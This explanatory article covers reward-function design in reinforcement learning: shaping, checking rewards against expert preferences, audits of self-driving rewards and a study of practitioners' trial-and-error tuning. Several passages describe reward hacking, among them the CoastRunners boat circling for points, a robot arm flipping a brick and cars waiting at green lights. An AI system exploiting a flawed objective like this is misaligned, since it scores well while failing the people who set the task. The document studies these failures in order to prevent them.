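# Specifying reward functions with domain experts: how reward design is checked and explained

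## What a reward function says, and who decides what it should say

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by letting it act, scoring what happens, and adjusting its behaviour to raise its total score. The rule that produces the scores is the reward function. Engineers have used the method to build programs that play Go and poker, to run the cooling in data centres and to fine-tune language models, and each time somebody had to decide what would earn points and how many. Textbooks mostly take that decision as given. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) counted four paragraphs in the field's standard textbook on how to write a reward when no measure of performance already exists. In practice the right reward is seldom obvious, and the people who can recognise good work, such as drivers, clinicians and racing engineers, are often not the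 people writing the code.

### From single rewards to a ranking

A state is a description of the situation at one moment. In a grid world, a toy problem often used in teaching, the state is the square the system occupies. An action is what the system does next, such as moving one square north. The policy is the system's rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly with some randomness, and training changes that rule. A trajectory, usually written τ, is the sequence of states and actions in one complete run. At each step, the reward function takes the state, the action and the state that followed, and returns a number.

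Training does not maximise any single one of these numbers. It maximises their sum over the run, the return:

G(τ) = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the first step, r₂ for the second, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. (Strictly, training maximises the expected return, an average over the runs a policy might produce, because neither the world nor the policy need behave the same way twice.)

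Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, use a grid world in which every step gives a reward of −1 until the system reaches a goal square. With no discounting, a three-step route has a return of −3 and a five-step route −5. The return is the negative of travel time, so training will clearly push towards short trips. Few rewards are this easy to interpret. For example, one trajectory might earn 1 point on its first step only, and another 2 points on its fifth step only. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the returns are 1 and about 1.31, so the second trajectory ranks higher. At γ = 0.8 they are 1 and about 0.82, so the first ranks higher, although the reward function is the same. The discount factor is therefore part of the specification, even if practitioners often choose it to help the learning algorithm.

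A reward function and a discount factor together rank every possible trajectory from highest return to lowest. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, illustrate this with a car. A safe drive to the destination has a return of 10, staying parked has 0, and a crash has −50, which is a sensible order. But a gamble that ends in a safe arrival nine times in ten and a crash the tenth time has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4. That ranks it above staying parked, though most people would rather stay parked. This reward favours setting off whenever the chance of a crash is below one in six, which is not obvious from the three returns alone.

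This ordering is what to compare with a person's judgement. A driver can't sensibly say whether a collision should carry a penalty of 50 points or 5,000, but can often say immediately which of two drives was better. Knox and colleagues argue that people in general find it hard to score consistently but sometimes easy to compare two trajectories.

### Who writes it, and what goes missing

In applied work, a domain expert and a reinforcement learning practitioner, or a team of each, usually design the reward function together. The expert knows the task but typically lacks training in reinforcement learning, so they contribute preferences, constraints and the outcomes to aim for. The practitioner then picks measurable quantities, called reward terms, gives each one a weight, and adds them up. Practitioners have recently begun using language models to draft the reward function. A person still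 has to tell the model what the task is, but the model then writes reward code, trains a policy on it, and revises the code based on the result. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) covers 14 published methods for automating this loop.

Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, break the translation from an expert's aims to a reward function into steps, which makes it fairly easy to see where some of the expert's meaning is lost. Take an expert who wants the car to "drive safely, drive smoothly". Asking why each of these matters leads to two more basic aims, fewer collisions and less discomfort for passengers. The car's computer has no ready measure of either, so the practitioner looks for stand-ins. Shi and Knox suggest peak acceleration or jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) for collisions, and a passenger satisfaction score for discomfort.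 But hard braking that saves a pedestrian also produces a high peak acceleration, and a simulator has no passengers to rate the ride. Shi and Knox warn that a measurable stand-in may not exist, may not be observable during training, or may be something a system can increase without achieving the aim it stands for.

Some of what the expert cares about may also be missing from the code. If no term covers passenger comfort, training gives comfort no value, and a reward for progress alone will tend to produce a car that lurches. An expert who insists that safety comes first has not said how much delay is acceptable to reduce the risk of a collision, so the practitioner has to choose the weights. The practitioner probably decides most on the expert's behalf when setting these weights, often without either of them noticing.

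It also matters which expert is consulted. Knox and colleagues list the parties with a stake in how a self-driving car behaves, including passengers, manufacturers, taxi companies, regulators, cyclists and people who live along the road. The weight each deserves varies by region and company, so the ideal might be many reward functions, or one that takes the local context as an input. As of 2021, they had found no research on measuring how closely a reward function conforms to these interests.

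### Paying for progress

The simplest reward function rewards only success, but an untrained agent almost never succeeds. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) gave a simulated robot arm 7.5 seconds to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. With a reward of 1 for stacked bricks and 0 otherwise, training made no progress. Random movements almost never stack two bricks, and an agent that receives only zeros cannot distinguish good attempts from bad ones.

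To teach a robot arm to stack bricks, Popov and colleagues added smaller rewards for intermediate steps: 0.125 for bringing the fingers close to the brick, 0.25 for lifting it, and further amounts that rose smoothly as the arm approached the brick and then the stacking site. When they rewarded only the lift and the stack, the arm made slow progress towards grasping. Rewarding the approach as well made it learn to grasp faster, but it didn't go on to stack. It learned to stack only with the full set of rewards. Adding rewards that guide learning but don't themselves measure the desired outcome is called reward shaping. Popov and colleagues also got the arm to stack using only the reward for success, by starting training runs partway along successful trajectories.

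Shaping rewards a particular way of doing a task, and the risk is that the system may learn only to collect that reward. In a small example from Knox's slides, a grid-world system gets 1 point for every step towards the goal and 0 for any other step. It can step forward and back for as long as the run lasts, earning a point each time round, so it scores more by never reaching the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping without this defect. Assign every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might be higher the closer the state is to the goal. Then, for a step from s to s', replace the reward r with

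r' = r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

A step towards the goal now earns something and a step back pays it out again. To see what happens to the return, write down what the added terms contribute at each step, discounting included:

- the first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- the third adds γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The positive part of each line cancels the negative part of the next. After T steps all that survives is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). In a run without end the first of these shrinks to zero, provided γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded; in a task that finishes, the designer can set the potential of the final state to zero. Either way

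G'(τ) = G(τ) − Φ(s₀).

Shaping subtracts the starting state's potential from each trajectory's return, so it cannot change the order of trajectories that share a starting state. If the starting states differ, the order can reverse. For example, a run with a return of 10 from a state whose potential is 5 drops to 5, while a run with a return of 7 from a state whose potential is 0 stays at 7. Muslimani and colleagues prove more generally that the order is preserved under every choice of potential only when the trajectories compared have the same distribution of starting states.

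*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows the converse, that any other change to the reward, except multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, can make a worse policy optimal unless one assumes more about the task. Changes that preserve the optimal policy do not repair a bad reward, because if r ranks trajectories wrongly, r' ranks them wrongly in the same way.

### Misspecification, and systems that exploit it

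Misspecification is a mismatch between the written reward and the intended objective, and it can go unnoticed for a long time. When a system learns to exploit the mismatch, its behaviour is called specification gaming or reward hacking. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines this as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification without achieving the intended outcome. Knox and colleagues reasonably object to both terms because the terms imply that the system is at fault for correctly optimising a flawed objective.

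The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described training a system on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game whose score comes from hitting targets along the route, not from progress round the course. They had assumed the score would reflect finishing the race. Instead, the trained boat circled in an isolated lagoon, knocking over the same three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet scored on average 20 percent more than human players. The reward was the game's own score, which was designed for human players, and nobody had checked whether it suited OpenAI's purpose. If the game had rewarded progress in the potential-based form, a circuit of the lagoon would have returned the boat to its starting potential and earned no reward.

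The other well-known example comes from 2017 work on brick stacking. Popov and colleagues rewarded a robot arm for lifting a brick at least 3 cm above the table, but at one stage they measured the height from the wrong point on the brick, its bottom face. The arm learned to flip the brick over, which raised the bottom face high enough to earn the reward and was much easier than picking the brick up.

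Both cases illustrate Goodhart's law, the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. People playing CoastRunners were trying to finish the race anyway, so a high score presumably went with finishing often enough. Training searches for whatever raises the score, including ways to score highly without finishing. The law applies to stand-ins for the real aims, not to the aims themselves. If saving fuel and avoiding collisions both matter and are weighted correctly, giving up some of one for more of the other can be an improvement. Giving up either for a stand-in, such as a bonus for staying in the centre of the lane, can leave everyone worse off even as the return rises.

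A system that behaves badly may also just not have learned yet, which calls for a different remedy. To check, Knox and colleagues suggest taking the trajectory with the unwanted behaviour, altering it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and computing the return of each version. If the bad version scores higher, the reward is at fault. The boat's reward fails this test. The reward for the arm that grasped the brick and went no further passes it. Holding a brick for all 150 steps of a run earns roughly 37 points at 0.25 a step, while arms that reliably stacked averaged over 100. The reward already favoured stacking, but the learner had got stuck. Better learners get stuck less, but Krakovna and colleagues observe that a strong algorithm may find an intricate exploit of a slight error that a weaker one would have missed, so the same reward can become more dangerous as the training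 improves.

### Two ways to check

One way to check a reward is to train a policy on it and watch what the policy does. Most practitioners do this, adjusting the reward after each look. It can reveal behaviour that nobody imagined, as it did with the lagoon. But it takes a lot of computation, since every candidate reward needs its own training run. In one round of automated design for a button-pressing robot, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* records eight candidate rewards, each trained for a million simulated steps. The best produced a policy that succeeded 89 percent of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded. Outside a simulator, training may also cause injury. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, point out that useful comparisons need examples of poor behaviour as well as good,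 which could harm patients when the task is giving insulin. And a designer who keeps adjusting a reward until one algorithm behaves well may end up with a reward that suits only that algorithm.

People watching a policy on video can also miss serious problems, because video doesn't show how much force it applies. In the *Bird's-Eye View* experiments, one policy trained to scratch a simulated patient's itch did well on the benchmark's own reward but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. Two raters judged whether tasks were complete, and their judgements correlated closely with the benchmark score in a set of simple manipulation tasks (0.78) but only loosely in the assistive tasks (0.36). Unseen force is a plausible explanation for the difference, though there were only two raters and both were authors.

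The alternative is to examine the reward without training anything, by reading its terms, computing the returns of a few trajectories, and checking whether a knowledgeable person would rank them the same way. For the parked car and the gamble, the calculation took one line. The trajectories can be hypothetical. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues build comparisons from imagined outcomes, such as few critical Covid cases under a long, strict lockdown versus more cases under looser rules.

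This check requires human judgement, sometimes a good deal of it. Ma, Seno and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, tested whether agreement with a stored set of preferences could predict which rewards would produce the preferred racing behaviour after training. It did clearly better than guessing only once the set held around 100 preferences, and those came from an AI model, which, unlike a person, does not get tired. The check also covers only the trajectories somebody thought to include. A list written in advance for CoastRunners would surely have included a fast finish, a slow finish and a crash, but it is hard to believe that anyone would have added a burning boat circling in a lagoon.

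## Self-driving cars: eight checks applied to published reward functions

A list of trajectories drawn up in advance will miss some surprises, but it can still catch gross errors. In driving, nearly everyone agrees on some comparisons, such as that a car staying parked is better than one driving halfway to work and crashing. Knox and colleagues used comparisons like this to check published reward functions. They collected 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find from a leading robotics or machine-learning venue, and studied ten in detail. For nine of those ten, they had to write to the authors to learn exactly what the task and its reward were.

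They worked through eight checks. A reward that fails any of these four has a fault:

- Unsafe shaping. The reward pays for a way of driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane, and the designer has neither used a method known to be harmless, such as potential-based shaping, nor argued that the payment does no harm.
- Wrong preference ordering. People agree that one trajectory is better than another, and the returns put them the other way round.
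- Wrong risk tolerance. The reward ranks a gamble above a safe alternative when people would refuse the gamble.
- Learnable loopholes. Trained cars keep doing something undesirable, and on inspection the reward pays for it.

The other four are warnings. They call for a closer look, which may find nothing wrong:

- Missing attributes. An outcome that people care about has no term in the reward.
- Redundant attributes. Two terms measure the same outcome. A penalty for collisions and a penalty for repair bills both charge for a dented bumper, though each also covers something the other doesn't.
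- Trial-and-error design. The designer adjusted the reward until one learning algorithm behaved well.
- Incomplete problem description. The publication leaves out part of the reward, the discount factor, the conditions that end a run or the length of a time step.

### Paying for driving habits

Of the 19 publications, 13 clearly used shaping, two arguably did, and four did not. The shaping rewarded cars for overtaking, or penalised them for changing lanes, for not steering straight, and in one case for having the turn signal on. Most of these terms encourage reasonable driving, but they are wrong in some situations. For example, a penalty for changing lanes also applies when a car moves over to avoid a pedestrian who is behaving erratically.

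Eight of the 13 were among the publications that Knox and colleagues studied in detail. None of the eight separated the guidance from the outcome it was supposed to serve. Only two acknowledged that they were shaping, and only one of those, a 2018 paper on a racing game, discussed the drawback. Its cars failed to take the best line partly because they were rewarded for staying in the centre of the track. Only three reported the return their policies achieved. Without that figure, a reader who learns that a car crashed often can't tell whether the car learned badly or learned exactly the behaviour that the reward favoured.

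Deciding what counts as shaping takes judgement, and sometimes knowledge that a machine-learning engineer won't have. One published reward function includes a term that rewards cars for keeping to the right-hand lane when it is free. Some US states legally require this of drivers who are not overtaking, so the term measures an outcome people want there. Elsewhere keeping right is only a habit, and the term would count as shaping.

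### A crash or a parked car

To check preference ordering, Knox and colleagues compared a car that never leaves its parking space with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They added up the rewards without discounting. They could do this for nine of the ten reward functions, because a collision appeared to be impossible in the tenth task. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher total than the parked car.

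| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving, in the paper that introduced the CARLA simulator (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town driving from camera images (2018) | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Racing video game (2018) | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Roundabout (2019) | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Motorway (2019) | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Town driving with a separate motion planner (2020) | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
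| Town driving along a computed path (2020) | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Junctions with blocked views (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd (2019) | about −2,342 | −120 | −31.42 |

Each reward has its own scale, so only the order within each row is meaningful. The figures are estimates. For example, Knox and colleagues assumed a route of 1 km where a publication gave no length. For the crowd task, their appendix lists a crash return of −515.71, which omits the part of the penalty that grows with speed. The full formula gives about −2,342, the value consistent with the rest of their calculation, but the order is the same with either figure.

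Under the CARLA reward, a drive that ends in a crash can score higher than staying parked. The car earns 1 point for every metre of progress, and by Knox and colleagues' account the reward deducts only 0.00002 points for total collision damage, which the car earns back in a fiftieth of a millimetre. A car that crashes halfway along a 1 km route earns 500 points for progress, gains 3 for its increase in speed and loses 2 for leaving its lane as it crashes. It ends with 501 points, compared with 0 for staying parked. In the roundabout task, a collision deducts 10 points, but a car moving at 5 metres per second earns 4.9 points every tenth of a second, so the penalty equals the reward for about a fifth of a second of driving.

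Crashes in a racing game hurt nobody, so that row shouldn't count for much. The other six reward functions are harder to excuse, because their designers surely didn't want crashes and could have found the problem with a few lines of addition.

### How much risk a reward accepts

The junction and crowd rewards rank a parked car above a guaranteed crash. Drivers usually face only a chance of a crash, and sometimes, as in a snowstorm, they decide the chance is too high and stay at home. A reward function also has such a threshold. Knox and colleagues call it the indifference point, the probability p of arriving safely at which setting off and staying parked have the same expected return.

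Take the earlier example again, with 10 for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. At the indifference point

0 = 10p − 50(1 − p)

so 60p = 50, and p = 5/6. A probability like this is hard to judge, so Knox and colleagues convert it to a distance:

kilometres per collision = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the number of completed trips per crash, here 5, and the 0.5 is the half trip that the car covers before it crashes. If a trip is 10 km, the result is 5.5 × 10 = 55 km per crash.

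The reward ranks driving above staying parked for any car that goes more than 55 km between collisions. At that rate, someone who commutes 10 km each way would crash about every third working day. A driving expert will call this absurd, even with no training in machine learning. The expert does need to know the trip length, because with the same three returns and 1 km trips, the threshold falls to 5.5 km.

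The same formula applies to the gamble of nine safe arrivals to one crash. With 10 km trips, that gamble works out to 95 km per collision. This is above the threshold of 55 km, so its expected return of 4 is higher than the parked car's 0. A reward that ranks success, parking and a crash correctly can therefore pass the check on ordering and still fail the one on risk.

Both rewards that had passed so far failed this check. For the junction task, p is 0.835, or about five clean crossings per crash. Each crossing is only about 20 metres long, so this comes to 0.11 km per collision. For the crowd task, p is 0.962 and the distance is 1.02 km per collision.

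For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the collision rate of a drunk teenage driver. They multiplied the rate of police-reported collisions among US drivers aged 16 and 17 by 37, a published estimate of how much a blood alcohol level of 0.08 or more raises the risk. By inference, this driver would crash about once every 2,000 km. Under the crowd reward, the strictest of the nine, driving would still score higher than staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often. Seven of the nine had no safety threshold, because even a certain crash scored higher than staying parked.

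The comparison is rough, because police reports miss minor bumps and a kilometre made up entirely of blind junctions is more dangerous than an average kilometre of road. But these two differences are too small to explain a factor of 2,000.

The same arithmetic can also be used to set a crash penalty. When staying parked earns 0, p / (1 − p) equals the crash penalty divided by the reward for success, which is 50 / 10 in the example. If an expert wants at least 2,000 km between collisions on 10 km trips, the car must complete 199.5 trips for each crash, so the penalty has to be 1,995 points instead of 50. Matching a sober driver aged 16 or 17 would require a penalty of about 74,000 points.

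### Whether a heavy penalty keeps the car parked

Designers choose small crash penalties so that the car keeps driving while it learns. An untrained car crashes almost every time it moves. If it loses 74,000 points per crash, it correctly learns that, at its present skill, it scores better by staying still. It then gets no practice and never improves.

Some evidence supports this worry, though less than first appears. *DriveMind* (2025) describes two baseline systems, whose only reward was a penalty for collisions, settling at close to zero speed. But that reward gives no credit for moving, so parking is the best policy even for a perfect driver. Another *DriveMind* baseline combined a reward for smooth driving with large safety penalties and was often overly cautious, which is more relevant to the objection.

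Knox and colleagues offer two ways round the problem. The car can start from a policy that already drives tolerably well, so that moving no longer usually ends in a crash. Or the collision penalty can start small and rise as the driving improves, until the shaping is gone and the penalty has the value people actually want. They add that no fixed lenient penalty would work, because the penalty that keeps a car moving depends on how well it currently drives, while what people want from a car stays the same.

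This answers the objection in principle, but in 2021 Knox and colleagues still listed demonstrating it in practice as future work. A learning algorithm can also discard the size of a large penalty. In his lecture slides, Knox gives the example of a reward function that assigns −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for reaching the goal. An algorithm that clips every reward to the range from −1 to 1 would treat the two as equal in size.

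Other designers penalize the car for standing still. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines a penalty for unnecessary stops with a collision penalty large enough to outweigh everything else. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) sets a base penalty of 5 for a collision and 3.5 for needless idling. If the idling penalty applies at every time step, two idle steps bring a larger penalty than a crash, and this reward, like some others, ranks a crash above a parked car.

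### Loopholes, and the four warnings

Knox and colleagues found no spectacular loopholes in the driving literature, and they suspect that designers had already removed them by trial and error. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) later described an odd loophole in the reward from Roach, a widely used system for learning to drive in CARLA. Roach rewards the car for matching a desired speed, which is zero at a red light. Cars trained on this reward sometimes learned to wait at green lights. The lights in CARLA stay red for a long time and green only briefly, so a car that waited through the green could soon collect reward for standing still at the next red, with no risk of a collision. In many training runs the car eventually stopped doing this, but after training it still slowed down as it approached a green light.

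All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had designed their rewards by trial and error, adjusting the weights or terms until the car drove satisfactorily. A later controlled study with thirty practitioners examined whether this practice makes a reward specific to one algorithm. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two situations: when the designer is tuning shaping rewards kept separate from the true reward, and when the designer learns something new about what the task requires by watching the car.

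An incomplete description of a reward function can make the other checks impossible. In the junction task, a car loses 0.05 points for each second it waits and 10 points for a collision. A parked car scores higher than one that crashes only because the run ends after 20 seconds. Without that limit, a car that waited longer than 202 seconds would have a lower return than one that crashed, so a reader who had the reward formula but not the time limit couldn't tell which outcome ranked higher. Only one of the ten publications gave its reward, discount factor, time step and ending conditions in full. The problem persists in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), which aims to reuse the reward from an earlier system, Gigaflow, and notes that the original article contradicts itself about stop lines.

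Adding a missing attribute to a reward function is harder than noticing that it is missing. Knox and colleagues tried to write a term for progress and began with the obvious choice, the share of the route completed. By that measure, a taxi that always stops halfway scores the same on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, but they would much rather use the second taxi. They also suggest expressing every term in money, so that the weights come from evidence about what people will pay instead of from tuning. Governments already put prices on some of the outcomes that are hardest to value. For 2020, the US Department of Transportation set the value of a statistical life, which it uses to weigh small reductions in the risk of death, at $11.6 million.

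### Applying the checks in complex traffic

In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) found only one comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards, the eight checks. They thought it hard to use because deciding by hand whether a reward unintentionally encourages bad behaviour is impractical in a domain as complex as driving. They call for an automatic framework, which might build on existing programs that generate dangerous traffic scenes.

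The objection is strongest against the check for loopholes, which requires somebody to imagine or observe the bad behaviour first. It is weaker against the comparison of a crash with a parked car, which takes a few lines once the task description is complete. But passing that comparison is a minimal requirement, and it doesn't show how a reward function treats a car merging into heavy traffic. There, a driver may have to weigh merging late against making the car behind brake hard, and an expert would want to compare dozens of cases.

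Their own review found many problems that the checks could catch. Nine publications had no term for comfort. Most of the reviewed publications added their reward terms together, often without weights, and none adapted the reward to the driving context. The most common safety term was a fixed penalty, which is the same for a scrape at low speed as for hitting a pedestrian at high speed.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) has since presented a method that trains a policy on a hand-written reward, collects people's preferences between trajectories, and uses them to correct the reward automatically. People still have to compare the trajectories. On benchmarks known for reward hacking, the method did substantially better than learning a reward from preferences alone.

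### Driving rewards since the review

No later survey appears to have applied all eight checks to a new set of driving rewards, but the task descriptions in recent work are detailed enough for some of the calculations. The results suggest that designers have become better at closing loopholes and adding missing attributes but have made little progress on risk.

Jaeger and colleagues, who cite the 2021 review, replaced the usual sum of shaped terms with a reward based mainly on the percentage of the route completed. Lesser offences such as speeding reduce the reward the car receives at that moment, and a collision ends the run and subtracts 1 point. A route is worth at most 100 points, so a car can't keep collecting reward forever by waiting at lights. When they quadrupled the amount of data behind each training update, the driving score of cars trained on the simpler reward rose from 21 to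 38. The score of cars trained on the shaped Roach reward fell from 34 to 2, because many of them stopped driving and collected points for good position and orientation. A shaped reward can therefore also teach a car to stay parked, even without a heavy penalty for crashing.

Yet the new reward fails the oldest check, which compares a car that crashes with one that stays parked. A completed route earns 100, a parked car 0, and a car that crashes halfway 50 − 1 = 49. Jaeger and colleagues kept the penalty small so that it would not discourage the car from starting to drive. Their final system still hit far fewer vehicles than Roach (0.36 against 2.42 on the benchmark's measure) and almost no pedestrians. A crash forfeits the rest of the route, so a car that can learn to finish earns more by avoiding one. This limits what the check can predict. The fault still matters for a car that can't learn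 to drive safely, because it earns more by driving than by parking if it gets past the first 1 percent of its route before crashing.

*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives 100 points for arriving and subtracts 50 for a collision. If we count only those two terms and score staying parked as 0, driving and staying parked have equal expected reward at p = 1/3, or two crashes for every arrival. That tolerance for crashes is odd in a reward meant to be risk-aware, though the paper's smaller step-by-step terms would shift the figure.

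Shaping is also still common. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists heading alignment, smooth steering and a small bonus for each time step without a collision among the usual terms. A parked car would also collect that bonus. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) takes a cleaner approach by training only on staying on the road, avoiding collisions and reaching the goal. It leaves comfort and lane position to a separate scoring function that chooses between possible manoeuvres while the car is driving.

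Researchers have also begun to train cars directly on benchmark scores. One is the Predictive Driver Model Score, or PDMS, which grades a four-second driving plan from 0 to 1:

PDMS = no collision × on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

Because the collision term multiplies everything else, a plan that causes an at-fault collision with another road user scores 0. A car that stays put safely and comfortably, with no progress, scores 7/12, so PDMS correctly ranks staying put above crashing. But a plan that is perfect except for some chance of such a crash has a higher expected score than staying put as long as the chance is below 5/12, or about 42 percent within four seconds. PDMS itself does little to prevent risks this large, though planners that start by imitating human drivers are unlikely to come close to this limit.

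PDMS also has missing attributes, including driving direction. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) built 42 pairs of trajectories that matched in almost everything the score measures, except that one of each pair drove on the wrong side. The wrong-way cars travelled an average of 8.8 metres against the traffic direction, but the mean difference in score was 0.00002. The problem also appears in trained systems. In the smaller version of the ReCogDrive planner, reinforcement learning on PDMS raised the score from 0.863 to 0.905 while compliance with the driving direction fell from 0.980 to 0.967. Another planner, NoRD, improved on both, though from a much lower starting point.

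PDMS includes a comfort term, but a plan simply passes or fails it at a threshold, and only 0.14 percent of plans failed in Zhu and colleagues' tests. The term therefore provides almost no training signal for making a ride smoother. Zhu and colleagues found a related problem in Plan-R1, a planner trained on a similar score from another benchmark. Its overall score rose with reinforcement learning, but so did its peak jerk, which passengers feel as a lurch, while its comfort pass rate barely changed.

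Designers have started to fill these gaps. The second version of the benchmark multiplies the whole score by a term for driving direction, as the first version did for collisions, and *DriveReward* (2026) adds points for obeying the law and following the route command. When Zhu and colleagues tested a system that searches for high-scoring plans, compliance with the driving direction rose slightly under the revised score.

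## Thirty practitioners write a reward for a small grid world

Every driving team that described its process had adjusted its reward by trial and error, but a published reward shows little about how its designer chose the numbers. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched thirty people design rewards for a task small enough for a computer to find the best policy under any reward they wrote.

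They also surveyed 24 practitioners from universities and corporate research labs who had designed a reward in the past year. Twenty-two of them (92 percent) had refined their latest reward by trial and error. Eighteen had judged it by watching the trained system, and 15 by plotting some measure of performance. Only two had scored example trajectories, which can be done without training the system first.

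### Food, water and four numbers

Booth and colleagues adapted the task, called Hungry-Thirsty, from a 2009 paper on where rewards come from. An agent spends 200 steps on a small grid with food in one corner, water in another and a few walls. At each step it moves one square, eats or drinks. Eating works only at the food and only when the agent is not thirsty, and it relieves hunger for one step. Drinking at the water relieves thirst, which then has a 0.1 chance of returning at each later step. The aim is to be fed for as many steps as possible, so a good agent drinks, walks to the food, eats until it is thirsty and returns to the water.

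The designer chooses four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not thirsty. One correct answer, taken directly from the aim, is to give 1 for every step when the agent is fed and 0 for every step when it is hungry. The table shows this answer alongside the rewards of two participants, whom Booth and colleagues call P25 and P23.

| | Hungry, thirsty | Hungry, not thirsty | Fed, thirsty | Fed, not thirsty |
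|---|---|---|---|---|
| The aim itself | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| P25 | −1.0 | 0.3 | −0.35 | 1.0 |
| P23 | −0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

### What the participants submitted

Participants came from four US research universities, and all had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research. Seventeen were PhD students, seven advanced undergraduates, five master's students and one a postdoctoral researcher. In a one-hour session, each participant chose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings, talking aloud while they worked. They had to train at least three agents, and a graph showed how many steps each agent spent fed. After 55 minutes they submitted their best combination.

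Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy under each submitted reward, using the participant's own discount factor, and counted how often an agent following that policy was fed. They called a reward valid for a layout if the agent was fed as often as it would be under the best policy for the true aim. Of the 30 rewards, 25 (83 percent) were valid when food and water were close together, but only 14 (47 percent) were valid when they were as far apart as possible. Even a perfect learner given one of the other 16 rewards would have done the task badly in some layouts.

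Grid size probably mattered. The first 12 participants worked on a 6 × 6 grid, and only four of their rewards passed the harder test. Booth and colleagues saw them struggling and switched to a 4 × 4 grid, where 10 of 18 rewards passed.

Luck may also have played a part. The software drew a new layout for each agent, and four of the 12 possible layouts put food and water in opposite corners. If all 12 were equally likely, someone who trained three agents had a (2/3)³ chance, about 30 percent, of never seeing one of these harder layouts. A reward tuned on the layouts its designer happened to see is only partial evidence of what the designer wanted, which is the premise of a method called inverse reward design.

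Almost everyone (97 percent) also shaped the reward, adding points or penalties for something other than being fed. The task didn't require this, because every available algorithm could learn from the true aim alone. But participants had a reason to do it, since shaping helps many algorithms learn this task faster and there was a $10 bonus for the ten agents with the best cumulative performance. In shaping the reward, however, most participants also changed which policy was best.

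### Scoring states one at a time

In 83 percent of the sessions, participants said they chose the numbers by asking how good each state was. P25 gave 1 to the best state, fed and not thirsty, and −1 to the worst, hungry and thirsty. Being hungry but not thirsty seemed better to P25 than being fed but thirsty, so P25 gave those states 0.3 and −0.35. P28 chose the highest and lowest values in the same way and said of one state in between, "I'll just assign some arbitrary small value."

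P25's list sensibly describes how pleasant each state is, but training maximises the sum of these numbers over the whole run, so how long the agent can stay in each state also matters. An agent at the water can drink at every step, never become thirsty and collect 0.3 each time without ever eating. Booth and colleagues report that this is the best policy under P25's reward.

A simplified calculation shows where this goes wrong. Suppose the agent has just drunk and the food is d steps away. Ignore discounting, the end of the run and the step spent drinking, and suppose thirst never returns before the agent reaches the food. A 0.1 chance per step then gives it 10 steps of eating on average. The walk out earns 0.3 a step, each step of eating earns 1, and the thirsty walk back loses 1 a step. The average per step over the round trip is

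- for d = 3: (3 × 0.3 + 10 × 1 − 3 × 1) / 16 = 7.9 / 16 ≈ 0.49
- for d = 9: (9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1 − 9 × 1) / 28 = 3.7 / 28 ≈ 0.13

These are the shortest and longest distances on the 4 × 4 grid. Staying at the water earns 0.30, so only the short trip is worth making.

The agent loses nothing on the walk out, because it earns 0.3 per step whether it walks or waits. Each step of eating earns 0.7 more than waiting, so ten of them gain 7 points. Each thirsty step on the way back earns 1.3 less than waiting, a loss of 3.9 points over three steps and 11.7 over nine. The break-even distance is about 5.4 steps. Under the true aim, waiting at the water earns nothing, so waiting would not be the better choice at any distance.

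The assumption about thirst overstates the value of the trip. If thirst can return on the way out, and the agent turns back when it does, the averages fall to about 0.32 for the short trip and −0.08 for the long one. P25's reward then barely favours eating even when the food is close. The same calculation for P23's reward gives 0.62 for the short trip and 0.39 for the long one, compared with 0.5 for staying at the water. This agrees with Booth and colleagues' finding that P23's reward was valid with food and water in adjacent corners but not in opposite ones.

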